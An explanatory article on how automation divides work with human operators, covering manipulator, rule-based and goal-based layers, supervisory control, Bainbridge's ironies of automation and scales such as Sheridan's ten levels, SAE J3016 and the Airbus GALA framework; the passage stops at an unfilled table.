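# Layers of automation and the operator's role in safety-critical systems

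## What automation takes over and what it leaves to the operator

Automation is the use of a machine to do a job that a person did before or could do. Cars, aircraft, chemical plants and air defence systems all use it, and nearly all of them still have a person who is responsible for what happens. As the machine takes over more jobs, that person usually does less by hand and monitors more, and occasionally has to take a job back quickly. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have treated this division of labour as a problem since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people and machines each do well.

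A single car journey can show most of the ways that automation and operator divide the work. On the motorway, a driver sets the cruise control to 110 km/h, and the car holds that speed uphill and downhill. She still steers, watches the traffic and decides whether 110 is sensible when it starts to rain, because basic cruise control will hold 110 even if there is a stationary lorry ahead. Automatic emergency braking is also on, but it does nothing until its sensors detect an obstacle that the car is about to hit. Then it brakes without waiting for her, and she can contribute very little in that second. Her job is to keep enough distance beforehand that the system never has to brake, and to take charge of the car after an emergency stop. At the edge of the city, she parks and gets into a driverless taxi. She enters an address, and software chooses the route, the lanes and when to pull out. She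 has no driving duties. The company that runs the taxi provides any supervision it needs, perhaps through a remote employee at a screen.

### Terms, and a test for each layer

Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human-computer interaction, repeat the standard definition of automation as a device or system that partly or fully performs a function that a human operator carried out or conceivably could. A function is one definable job within a system, such as holding speed or choosing a route. The operator is the person responsible for the system while it runs, such as a driver, a pilot, a member of a weapon crew or a remote supervisor. The woman in the taxi is a passenger, not an operator, although she gave the taxi its destination.

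Cruise control works through a feedback loop. A sensor measures the car's speed, and the controller subtracts it from the setpoint, the speed it has to hold. If the setpoint is 110 km/h and the measured speed is 106, the error is 4 km/h, so the controller adds engine power. The car speeds up, the sensor measures again and the error shrinks. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, explains that engineers call such a system "closed" because one can start at any point in it and work round to the same point again. A driver who holds 110 without cruise control completes the same loop herself by watching the speedometer and adjusting the accelerator.

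A mode is a state of the system that determines which rules or control laws are active. Many cruise controls have a standby mode, which they enter when the driver touches the brake. The system then keeps the set speed in memory but stops acting on the engine. The dashboard may still show the set speed, and a driver who misses the change of mode will believe that the system is maintaining it when neither the system nor the driver is.

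Machine functions fall into three layers, according to the kind of activity the machine takes over. In a manipulator function, the operator sets a value and the machine holds it, as when a driver sets the speed for cruise control. In a rule-based function, engineers decide in advance which action follows which condition. For emergency braking, they specify how close a collision must be before the car brakes and how hard it then brakes. The driver neither writes the rule nor triggers it. In a goal-based function, the machine chooses the steps towards an objective within set limits. A self-driving taxi's software, for example, works out how to reach an address while obeying traffic law and staying in the area it may serve. These names condense several older schemes, including Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based types.

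The borders between the layers are not perfectly sharp. A cruise controller also "chooses" each small change of engine power, and a route planner also consists of instructions that somebody wrote. For the operator, the layers differ in how well she can predict what the system will do. She can predict what cruise control will do on a hill and, with the manual, roughly when the emergency brake will fire, but not which street a driverless taxi will take at a junction that a burst water main has just closed. The layers also stack. A driverless taxi still contains a speed controller, but the planning software sets its target speed, so a person who hands over the choice of steps also hands over the choice of speed.

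### Layer and level

The layer is the kind of activity being automated. The level of automation is how much of a given function the machine does rather than the operator. One well-known scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treated layer and level separately by asking which functions a designer should automate and to what extent.

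| Function | Layer | What the machine does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding speed (cruise control) | Manipulator | All of it, until she brakes or switches it off | Picks the speed, judges whether it still suits the road |
| Braking before a collision | Rule-based | All of it, within the conditions it was designed for | Keeps her distance, brakes earlier herself |
| Staying in lane (warning only) | Rule-based | Detects the drift and sounds a tone | Steers back |
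| Choosing a route (navigation display) | Goal-based | Proposes a route | Accepts or rejects it, then drives it |

Cruise control works at the lowest layer but performs its function almost completely, while the navigation display works at the highest layer and only makes suggestions. The systems in two of the rows share a layer but require quite different things of the driver, because one of them gives a warning, which is useless unless she acts on it.

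If the manufacturer sold this car as "semi-automated", the label would be accurate, but the driver could not tell from it whether she must brake for the stationary lorry. Hawley and colleagues report a complaint by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that laymen tend to think of a system as either manual or automatic, when all-or-none control is the exception. The mixture can also change over time. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that a process plant may be automatic during normal running and shut-down but manual during start-up and abnormal conditions, so the operator of an "automated" plant may have different jobs at different hours of the same day. Labels that mention the person do not necessarily help either. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that describing a human as "in", "on" or next to "the loop" communicates little about what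 control or oversight that human actually has. This seems right for the car, whose driver is simultaneously in the steering loop, outside the speed loop and only near the emergency brake.

### Directing a computer that directs the process

When a driver switches on cruise control, she stops working the accelerator and instead instructs a system that works it for her. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which the operator directs a computer and the computer directs the process. Sheridan (1984) drew it as two loops in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*. In the lower loop, the computer sends commands to the machinery and reads back measurements. In the upper loop, the operator sends instructions to the computer and reads its displays. He also divided the computer into a human-interactive part, which communicates with the operator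 in human-oriented language, and one or more task-interactive parts, which run the machinery. Distance or delay often separates the first part from the others. According to Hawley and colleagues, the idea came from the problem of controlling distant spacecraft. Signals take minutes or hours to reach them, so nobody on the ground can steer them in real time, and Sheridan proposed placing some of the control intelligence on board.

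Definitions of the term differ in how much the computer must do by itself. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes a strict definition from Sheridan's 1992 book, in which the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop". Hawley and colleagues quote a looser one from the same book, in which the computer only has to connect the operator with the process through sensors and effectors. Cruise control meets both definitions. A flight computer that only translated the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces would meet just the looser one, and as far as practice and attention are concerned, the pilot would still be flying by hand.

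Sheridan argued that five functions remain with the person across a wide range of automated systems. A driver using cruise control plans when she decides to take the motorway and keep to a moderate speed. She teaches (Sheridan's word for giving the computer its instructions) when she sets the speed to 110 km/h. She monitors when she checks the speedometer and the road, and intervenes when she brakes or changes the setting. She learns when she notices that the car runs a little fast on long descents and allows for it next time.

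Hawley and colleagues describe three nested loops that connect these functions. The innermost is monitoring, where one check leads to the next and an odd reading leads to a closer look. The middle loop runs from intervening back to teaching, because a person who has stepped in usually has to give the computer a new target afterwards, as when the driver who braked for roadworks sets 80. The outermost loop runs from learning back to planning, and on a car journey it may be completed only once a trip. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which applies the five functions to programmers who supervise AI coding agents, has only two loops, with no separate one for monitoring. The number of functions is a matter of convenience. Sheridan's 1984 report lists six, with a separate entry for discovering that the computer has failed or finished. His *Automation*, a short statement of his position, also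 lists six, this time including "diagnosing". Diagnosing should probably be a separate function in safety-critical work, since noticing that something is wrong and knowing what is wrong require different knowledge.

The five functions differ in importance from layer to layer. With a manipulator function, the operator teaches by entering a number and monitors by comparing that number with a gauge. With a rule-based function, the engineers did most of the planning and teaching in advance, and the operator has to know their rule well enough to notice when it does not fit the situation. With a goal-based function, the operator states an objective and its limits, then has to judge a course of action that she did not work out, with no gauge that shows the right answer.

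This monitoring depends on situation awareness. The term comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives her 1995 definition as perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their likely future status. A driver can see brake lights ahead without realising that they mean a queue, or recognise the queue but fail to foresee that at 110 she will reach it in six seconds. Hawley and colleagues note that automation does not remove the need for situation awareness, and that a poor implementation can make it harder to maintain.

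### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published the classic account of the problems with the tasks that automation leaves to the operator. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical and power plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued against designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out. Her first objection is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. This is the weakest part of her case, as she partly admits, because people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. Her second objection does not depend on figures. A designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and nobody chose those tasks because they suit a person or belong together. Hawley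 and colleagues add that when the remaining tasks do not form a coherent set, the operator has trouble forming a mental model of how the process turns inputs into outputs, and without one is unlikely to manage as a manual backup.

The operator typically still has to monitor the automatic system and take over or call someone if it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the operator's ability to do either.

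Manual skill is the first thing an operator loses to automation. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, whereas a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when he takes over. He takes over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and if his skill has faded, he will struggle to tell whether the swings on his display come from the fault or from his own adjustments.

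Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they come to understand a process mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators, she wrote, would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions about the plant rather than a list of readings. This is close to what Endsley later called situation awareness, and a person who has to take over within seconds starts without it.

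People monitoring an automated system cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. A good controller can make matters worse by compensating for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge thought the most serious problem was that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, because it was installed to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make those decisions, it is unclear what qualifies it to accept them.

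Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, and some of the studies she cites found benefits from automation. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft itself reported planning more deeply with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. Her argument therefore applies most strongly where the machine does nearly everything on ordinary days and the designers still count on a person for the rest. It does not show that automation makes operators worse in general. The remote supervisor of driverless taxis seems to fit that description well, since the supervisor receives the cases the software could not settle. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to training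 and written procedures. It argues that designers use these to control human variability, although few such measures would work without people who adapt.

The remedies Bainbridge proposed in "Ironies of Automation" depend on how fast things fail. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable. If no such response can be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that the process should not be built. Operators can handle slower failures if they have practised. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impossible. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The plants that work best may need to spend the most on training, because their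 operators get the least practice on the job.

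## Frameworks that sort automation by layer of activity

Researchers have developed several ways to sort the activities that machines take over, usually with one kind of machine in mind, such as a power plant, a robot arm or a car. The names manipulator, rule-based and goal-based summarize the frameworks below, but no known publication uses all three together, so the summary has no single author.

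Nearly all the frameworks run from fast corrections at the bottom to slow decisions about aims at the top. Despite this shared order, they are not interchangeable, because some sort human behaviour while others sort tasks or machines, so a system that sits low in one can sit high in another.

### Sorting what people do

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of industrial plants, distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and takes little conscious attention. An experienced driver keeps her car in the middle of the lane this way, and could not easily explain how. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a rule she already has, from training or from what worked last time. A driver brakes at a red light, for example, without reasoning about cross traffic. Knowledge-based behaviour starts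 when a person has no rule for an unfamiliar situation. She has to set an explicit goal, think of a plan and check it against her understanding of how the system works. A driver has to do this if her accelerator sticks and she has never considered how to respond.

Rasmussen wanted to help designers anticipate errors and choose displays. A slip of the hand needs a different remedy from a wrong rule or a misunderstanding of the plant. The type of behaviour depends on the person as well as the task. Changing gear, for example, takes a learner's full attention in her first lesson and almost none a year later. The scheme does not include machines, although Hawley and colleagues later applied it to air defence. Using it for automation requires identifying which type of behaviour a machine replaces, and the machine may do the task quite differently from a person.

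Another of Rasmussen's models, the decision ladder, clarifies how rules relate to reasoning. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems*, explain it as a ladder with two legs. An operator climbs one leg by noticing a deviation and examining the plant until she understands what is happening. She descends the other by working out a task that will return the plant to the desired state. If she recognises the pattern and has a procedure ready, she can cross partway up instead. Rule-based behaviour is roughly this shortcut, which saves time but goes wrong when she mistakes an unfamiliar pattern for a familiar one.

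Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, divided control into four layers in his extended control model. Tracking means correcting small deviations from target values, regulating means choosing those values, monitoring means following the plan and revising it, and targeting means setting the overall aims. Lundberg and Johansson illustrate the lower layers with a cyclist who wants to overtake another. Tracking keeps his bicycle on its line, while regulating sets the speed and line he needs to pass. If the road becomes slippery, he may notice that he is close to losing control and has not yet reached passing speed. He needs both facts to decide whether to go on.

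All four layers can be active at once. Analysts use the model to trace how a slip in tracking leads to the loss of an overall aim, and they can assign any layer to a person or a machine. For example, cruise control takes over tracking speed and leaves the driver to regulate it.

### Sorting the task

Edmund Donges, an automotive engineer, divided driving into navigation, guidance and control. Navigation is choosing the route. Guidance is choosing the lane, speed and manoeuvres needed to follow the route through traffic. Control is using the steering wheel and pedals to keep the car on that course. A driver may make one navigation decision in an hour, but she makes guidance decisions every few seconds on a busy road and corrects the steering almost continuously. Each task sets the target for the one below it. If she decides to leave the motorway at the next exit, she then has to find a gap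 in the exit lane (guidance) and steer into it (control).

Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Levels of Automation*, describe how researchers generalised this division to other kinds of system. Pacaux-Lemoine and Flemisch (2019), in *Layers of shared and cooperative control, assistance, and automation*, accordingly distinguish operational, tactical and strategic levels of activity, which in a car correspond to control, guidance and navigation, and give examples from aviation, driving, robotics and manufacturing. They separate these levels from the type of function that person and machine share, which may be gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying it out. A system that warns of lane drift and one that steers the car back are therefore both operational, but the machine performs a different function in each. Flemisch and colleagues add a layer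 for the cooperation itself, because somebody has to manage the division of work between person and machine.

Flemisch and colleagues distinguish these layers, which help engineers structure the system, from modes, which drivers and pilots experience along with the transitions between them. One mode might automate only the operational layer, and another might add lane changes. A manufacturer could build a mode for every technically possible combination, but users can tell only a limited number apart.

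The word "operational" can confuse readers of research on both cars and weapons because its meaning differs between the two fields. In traffic research, the operational layer is the lowest and concerns steering and braking, while in military doctrine the operational level lies between tactics and strategy and concerns whole campaigns.

### Sorting the machine

Paul Milgram and colleagues, who worked on remotely controlled robots, proposed a five-level continuum to describe how much of the control loop stays with the operator. At the first level, the operator makes every decision and controls every motion. At the second, the operator moves a master device and a remote manipulator copies the movement, so the machine only has to compute the motor commands needed to reproduce it. At the third, the operator directs the robot's motion in a command language. At the fourth, the operator supervises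 and gives directions when needed. Milgram did not clearly define the fifth level, which a later review describes as the human getting out of the loop. The continuum makes its finest distinctions at the bottom, where the manipulator layer lies, and hardly distinguishes a robot that follows rules from one that plans.

Roboticists have also built layers into the software itself. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, describes a robot arm whose software has three tiers. The control tier consists of skills, which are small programs such as one that moves the arm to a given location. Dozens of skills can run hundreds of times a second, and only this tier deals directly with the arm. The sequencing tier contains methods for carrying out each step of a job, and it switches skills on and off as circumstances change. If one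 method fails, it tries the next, until one works or none are left. The planning tier receives a goal, such as completing a set of experiments, and produces a list of actions for the robot and the people working with it. It keeps checking the plan and makes a new one if the plan is no longer valid.

The test job resembled maintenance in space. The arm had to open an experiment bay, exchange a battery whose exact position was unknown, tighten two bolts and hold up crystals for a human expert to judge. A person had to remove the heat-shielding blanket first, because the arm was not dexterous enough. The operator could intervene at any tier by driving the joints directly, taking over a single step, or requesting changes from the planner, which made them as far as the hard constraints allowed.

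Handing a step back to the robot was harder than taking it over. A person might leave a fastener unsecured or put a tool down at a slightly different angle, and the robot would then act on wrong information about the bay. Kortenkamp and colleagues therefore had the robot locate an item again when its last known position was old or an operation on it had failed. How much the robot has to recheck probably depends on the tier at which the person stepped in, because a few minutes of direct control can move anything within reach, while a new plan changes nothing in the bay until somebody carries it out.

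Writers on weapons commonly distinguish automatic, automated and autonomous systems. As the defence analyst Paul Scharre defines them, an automatic weapon responds to a simple trigger, such as pressure on a landmine. An automated weapon uses more inputs and more complicated rules. A ship's defensive gun, for example, may check an incoming object's speed, height and heading before it fires. An autonomous weapon pursues a goal that its user knows, but the user does not know exactly how it will pursue that goal. The terms indicate how complex and how predictable a weapon is, and Scharre accepts that there are no sharp boundaries between them. British military doctrine has treated "automatic" and "automated" as one category, for systems whose output is predictable because they follow predefined rules.

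Murphy (2019), in the textbook *Introduction to AI Robotics*, draws a similar line between automation and autonomy for robots in general. Her example of automation is the industrial robot, and her examples of autonomy are the robots that explore Mars. The designers of the Mars robots could only estimate the environment, and the robots have to adapt or replan for their mission to succeed. On this view, part of the difference lies in the machine's environment. The same route-following software might count as automation in a factory hall with marked floors but be of little use on Mars.

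### Sorting what passes between person and machine

Lundberg and Johansson designed a framework for work in which control moves back and forth between people and several automated systems. They combined Hollnagel's layers with models of situation awareness and Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a plant at usually five levels, from its physical parts up to its purpose. Writers on automation also cite Rasmussen for his distinction between skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour, which describes the operator rather than the plant.

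The resulting framework has six levels of autonomy in cognitive control. The lowest is the physical level, which covers objects and their properties. The implementations level covers the assignment of particular resources to a job and the timing of their actions. The generic level covers plans and procedures that people can settle before the work begins. The values level covers trade-offs between criteria, the effects level covers overall goals, and the frames level covers what kind of situation it is.

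A person might intervene in an automated system at any of these levels. For example, an operator supervising delivery drones could tell the system that one flight is an emergency transport (frame), give it a new goal (effects), or alter its priorities (values). She could also change the type of plan it uses (generic), adjust how it carries out the plan (implementations), or withdraw some of its drones (physical).

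Lundberg and Johansson assign each exchange to a level according to its subject, regardless of the device used. A lever that sets a vehicle's speed belongs to the physical level, while an identical lever that sets how the automation balances two goals belongs to the values level. If an operator cannot tell which of these levers she is holding, a description of the machine alone would not reveal the problem. The framework can also describe automation controlling the operator. When a ground proximity warning system issues an instruction to pull up, the pilot has practically no alternative but to obey, so the system briefly controls him.

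Two cases illustrate the framework, one an episode from an air traffic control tower simulator and the other a procedure from a design concept for managing drone traffic. These show that the levels can describe such work in detail. Finding out whether designers who use the levels build safer systems would require a comparison between designs.

### The frameworks side by side

The table puts each framework's categories under the layer they most resemble. Several of the matches are loose.

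| Framework | What it sorts | Nearest to manipulator | Nearest to rule-based | Nearest to goal-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's types of behaviour | How a person controls her own actions | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
| Milgram's continuum | How much of a robot's control stays with the operator | Copying motion, obeying motion commands | No category of its own | Supervised or independent operation, if the robot plans |
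| Three-tier robot architecture | Parts of the robot's software | Control (skills) | Sequencing | Planning |
| Donges's driving tasks | Scope of the task | Control | Guidance | Navigation |
| Layers of cooperation | Scope of the task | Operational | Tactical | Strategic |
| Hollnagel's extended control model | Parts of one control activity | Tracking | Regulating | Monitoring, targeting |
| Levels of autonomy in cognitive control | Subject of an exchange between person and machine | Physical, implementations | Generic | Values, effects, frames |
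| Weapon terms | Complexity and predictability of the machine | None | Automatic, automated | Autonomous |

The three-tier architecture fits best, because each tier is a separate piece of software that does its own kind of work. The task frameworks fit worst in the middle column. Guidance and tactical decisions are about lanes and manoeuvres, and a machine can make them either by following fixed rules or by planning. The match therefore holds for many existing systems, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

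### Where the frameworks disagree

A satnav does a strategic task, choosing the route for a whole journey. It uses a fixed algorithm that engineers specified completely, so the same map and traffic data always produce the same route. A neural network that keeps a car in its lane does an operational task, which is the lowest layer, but it learned its rule for turning camera images into steering angles from examples. Sorting by the scope of the task puts the satnav above the neural network, while sorting by how fully people specified the machine's logic in advance reverses the order.

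The manipulator, rule-based and goal-based layers are defined by what the machine has to decide, not by the scope of its task or the type of logic it uses. A satnav's function is therefore goal-based. Its algorithm is fixed, but that does not help the driver much because she cannot run it in her head. A lane-keeping network's function is to hold the car at a steady position, so it belongs to the manipulator layer along with cruise control. It is harder to predict than cruise control, however, because its manual cannot list all the road markings and shadows that will confuse it. It therefore makes sense for a safety assessment to record the scope of the task and the type of logic as well as the layer.

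The top level of Rasmussen's scheme is also a poor match for goal-based functions, although the table puts them in the same column. Knowledge-based behaviour is what people do when no existing rule fits. A route planner works on a familiar type of problem, with a complete map and a known measure of success. If a flood has made half the roads impassable and the map has not been updated, the planner does not reason about the flood and recommends a road that is under water. The driver then has to work out which roads lie high enough to be dry, which is knowledge-based behaviour. So a machine can take over the choice of steps and still leave the person with the hardest type of behaviour in Rasmussen's scheme.

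The terms automatic, automated and autonomous weapon do not match the three layers in order, because they do not include a manipulator layer. A landmine is an automatic weapon, but it does not hold a value that a soldier commands. It acts when a condition is met, which makes it a rule-based system with a single, very simple rule. The motor that turns a gun to the bearing its crew has entered does perform a manipulator function, but none of the three terms was meant for it.

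*Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (2019), a review, puts its lower levels in the same order as the layers here, but it doesn't reserve the word "goal" for an objective that leaves the steps open. It ranks robots that adjust themselves to a "goal status" set by a person below robots that perform simple rule-based tasks, which appears to reverse the order of rule and goal. The order is the same because a goal status of this kind is a setpoint, a state to reach and hold, like the target temperature of a thermostat.

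Other scales are ambiguous because one system can fit two levels. *Viewpoint* (2018), an essay on AI and labour, lists many levels of mechanisation and groups them by type of control, from open-loop machines that perform a fixed sequence to machines that plan while they run. Cruise control fits one level because it changes speed according to a measurement. It also fits a level four steps higher, in the planning group, because it corrects its performance while operating. Parr, in *An Introduction to Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a scale from 0 to 5 for whole systems in air and space defence. His level 1 describes the machine's logic (basic processing with preset instructions), while his level 4 describes how much work remains for people (the system needs them only in extreme cases). A defence system that followed preset rules and almost never needed help would fit both levels.

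### Carrying out a procedure or choosing one

In *Global Automation Atlas*, the economists Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a large language model to classify 18,797 work tasks in 124 countries by whether and how machines could do them. They separated rule-based from goal-based functions in their instructions to the model, which distinguish automation that "executes a predefined procedure" from automation that selects, updates or optimises a procedure, route, schedule or control action under objectives and constraints.

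Two other instructions that Garg and colleagues gave the model are useful for safety-critical systems. The first was to classify a system by its final output, not by its most sophisticated component. By this standard, emergency braking that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians is not a goal-based function if the car responds only by braking in a fixed way. The second was to record separately whether learned software was essential, meaning that the task would not be automated in much the same way without it. Garg and colleagues found that AI was more often central to planning and control than to rule-based work, which may be why people confuse the use of AI with the layer of automation.

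The criterion needs adapting before it can be used on vehicles and weapons. Garg and colleagues have a separate category for physical actions, which would cover most of what a car or a missile does. They also include control actions among the things a planning system may update, and cruise control updates a control action several times a second to meet an objective. To keep cruise control out of the goal-based layer, the criterion has to consider only the choice of steps and ignore the size of each correction. Their main checks do not test this boundary. A second language model agreed with 95 per cent of the classifications it checked to within one step on a four-step scale, but that scale measures how exposed a task is to automation, not which layer it belongs to.

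The F-16 fighter has a system that prevents it from flying into the ground when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. It compares the aircraft's course with a stored terrain map and warns the pilot if a collision is close. If he does not respond, it takes over, levels the wings and brings the aircraft to a safe altitude. The function is rule-based because the recovery is a set procedure, even though the calculation behind the warning is demanding and the system, which overrides the pilot, has more authority than almost any other on board. A pilot who regains consciousness knows what the aircraft has been doing. He also knows that it has not steered around other aircraft, because the system cannot detect them.

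Some automated cars have a minimum risk manoeuvre, which Flemisch and colleagues describe as an emergency mode meant to prevent the worst until the driver can take over again. The term covers both executing a set procedure and choosing one. One car may switch on its hazard lights and brake to a halt in its own lane, while another may look for a hard shoulder, estimate whether it can get there with a failing sensor, and otherwise choose the slow lane. The second design is probably safer on a motorway, where a stationary car in a running lane is itself a hazard. It is also harder to supervise, because the supervisor must find out where the car chose to go and whether that was sensible, and a report that it "performed a minimum risk manoeuvre" doesn't include this information.

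The sequencing tier of the robot arm is the hardest of these cases to classify. It is more consistent to call it rule-based, although it selects among methods and so would count as goal-based on a literal reading of the criterion. The tier executes a single long procedure with many branches: people wrote every method in advance, along with the conditions for using it, and the tier moves on to another when one fails. It never compares the likely results of two methods to see which serves the goal better. "Goal-based" is then reserved for machines that weigh possible steps against an objective, as the planning tier does. This distinction may not match the operator's experience. She can remember a list of four methods and predict which one comes next, but with several hundred, she can predict the arm hardly better than if it were planning.

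## Scales of how much of a function is automated

Scales of automation describe how systems in the same layer differ in how much they leave to the operator. For example, a driver can ignore the route on a navigation display, whereas a driverless taxi's software follows the route it chooses.

### Ten levels of deciding and acting

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the manipulators and sensors used to search for and recover objects. The scale's ten levels describe how an operator and a computer can share a decision. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000, which Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) reproduces, and adds the last column.

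| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if she approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Carries it out unless she vetoes it within a limited time | The computer acts |
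| 7 | Acts, then informs her | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her only if she asks | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs her only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her | The computer acts |

If the operator is busy elsewhere, a level 5 system waits for her approval, but a level 6 system acts once the time for a veto runs out, possibly carrying out an action she has never looked at. The usefulness of her veto depends on how long she has to use it, yet a two-second limit and a two-minute limit both count as level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards, which matters if she can still correct the result.

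The numbers are ranks, so the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 5 to 6. An average level for a whole vehicle therefore has no clear meaning.

The scale also does not account for help given before a decision. A sonar display that removes noise and marks probable wreckage does much of the operator's work but proposes no action, so on a strict reading it belongs at level 1, the same level as a system that gives no help.

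### A level for each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues divided functions into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. In a hospital, for example, a machine could flag a patient's abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the pump that delivers the drug. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a doctor may choose the treatment herself after a fully automatic diagnosis.

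Two systems described by their level of automation at each stage do not always have a clear order. One is more automated than the other if it is at least as automated at every stage and more automated at at least one. But if one does more of the analysis and the other does more of the acting, ranking them requires deciding which stage counts for more.

### Six levels for road vehicles

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, returned to a single number in J3016, its standard for driving automation. Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, identifies five variables behind the standard's levels: controlling speed, steering, detecting and responding to objects and events, fallback (what happens after a failure or a change in conditions), and the environment in which the function can work.

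| SAE level | Speed and steering | Detecting and responding to events | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system requests it | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
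| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The driver's work changes most between SAE levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, so the driver does less by hand than at level 1, but she must still watch the road the whole time. At level 3, she may stop watching, provided she can take over when the car requests it.

Strictly, a level applies to the driving feature in use rather than to the car, since one car may offer several features. The levels also cover only sustained control. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that the standard excludes automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, although both intervene in functions that it covers. A car can therefore brake automatically while being driven at level 0. Kaliardos accepts that the scheme may suit its stated purpose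 of describing systems rather than prescribing how to build them. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, go further and call the levels used by the US road safety regulator a liability for both design and regulation.

### An arrival manager, stage by stage

In *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024) at Airbus Defence and Space kept the four stages and tried to make the levels easier to assign. They label the stages A to D and give each six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 0 the operator has at most simple aids, such as binoculars or pen and paper. Levels 1 and 2 cover simple and complex functions under her control. At level 3 the function runs under her supervision, at level 4 she can check it, and at level 5 it is cut off from her.

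For acquiring and analysing information, the upper levels depend on who controls the criteria, such as those for filtering out data. At level 2 the operator sets the criteria. At level 3 the designers or the system set them and she can change them, at level 4 she can only see them, and at level 5 she can neither see nor change them. For decisions, the system waits for her approval at level 2, gives her time to veto at level 3, only informs her at level 4 and doesn't inform her at level 5. For actions, she must be ready to step in immediately at level 2, or within a reasonable time after a prompt at level 3. She can interrupt the system at level 4, but not at level 5.

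Ruscio and colleagues apply this to an arrival manager, a tool that helps air traffic controllers put incoming flights in order. It continuously calculates a sequence and a planned time for each flight from flight plans, radar, weather, routes and a model of how the aircraft performs. They classify it as follows:

- **Acquiring information, A3.** The system gathers the data by criteria that the controller can see and change if necessary.
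- **Analysing it, B5.** The system does the complex calculation and informs the controller of the results.
- **Deciding, C2.** The system can preselect advice for the controller to approve, for example that a flight should lose two minutes to fit its place in the sequence.
- **Acting, D0.** The controller gives the crew the instructions for this herself.

The B5 rating is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions, which describe level 5 as completely decoupled from the human. The controller is not decoupled from the analysis, because she reads its results and acts on them. If B5 means only that she cannot see the criteria, it describes a real difficulty, because she can judge whether a sequence looks reasonable but cannot tell why the system put a certain flight fourth. This is Bainbridge's problem of checking a computer's decisions, confined here to one stage.

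For busier traffic, Ruscio and colleagues suggest raising the decision stage to C3 and the action stage to D4 while leaving the first two stages unchanged. The system would then preselect instructions for absorbing a delay early, which the controller could veto, and send aircraft a controlled time of arrival under her monitoring. This would save her many radio calls. But at her busiest times, it would also replace giving instructions, which she cannot skip, with supervising the system, which she can neglect without noticing. Whether she benefits probably depends on how many proposals reach her at once and how long she has to veto each one.

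### One car on the grid

A car with basic cruise control, automatic emergency braking and a navigation display has one function in each layer. The grid below applies the Airbus levels to that car. Some of the numbers are debatable, and they would change with the car's design.

| Function and layer | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
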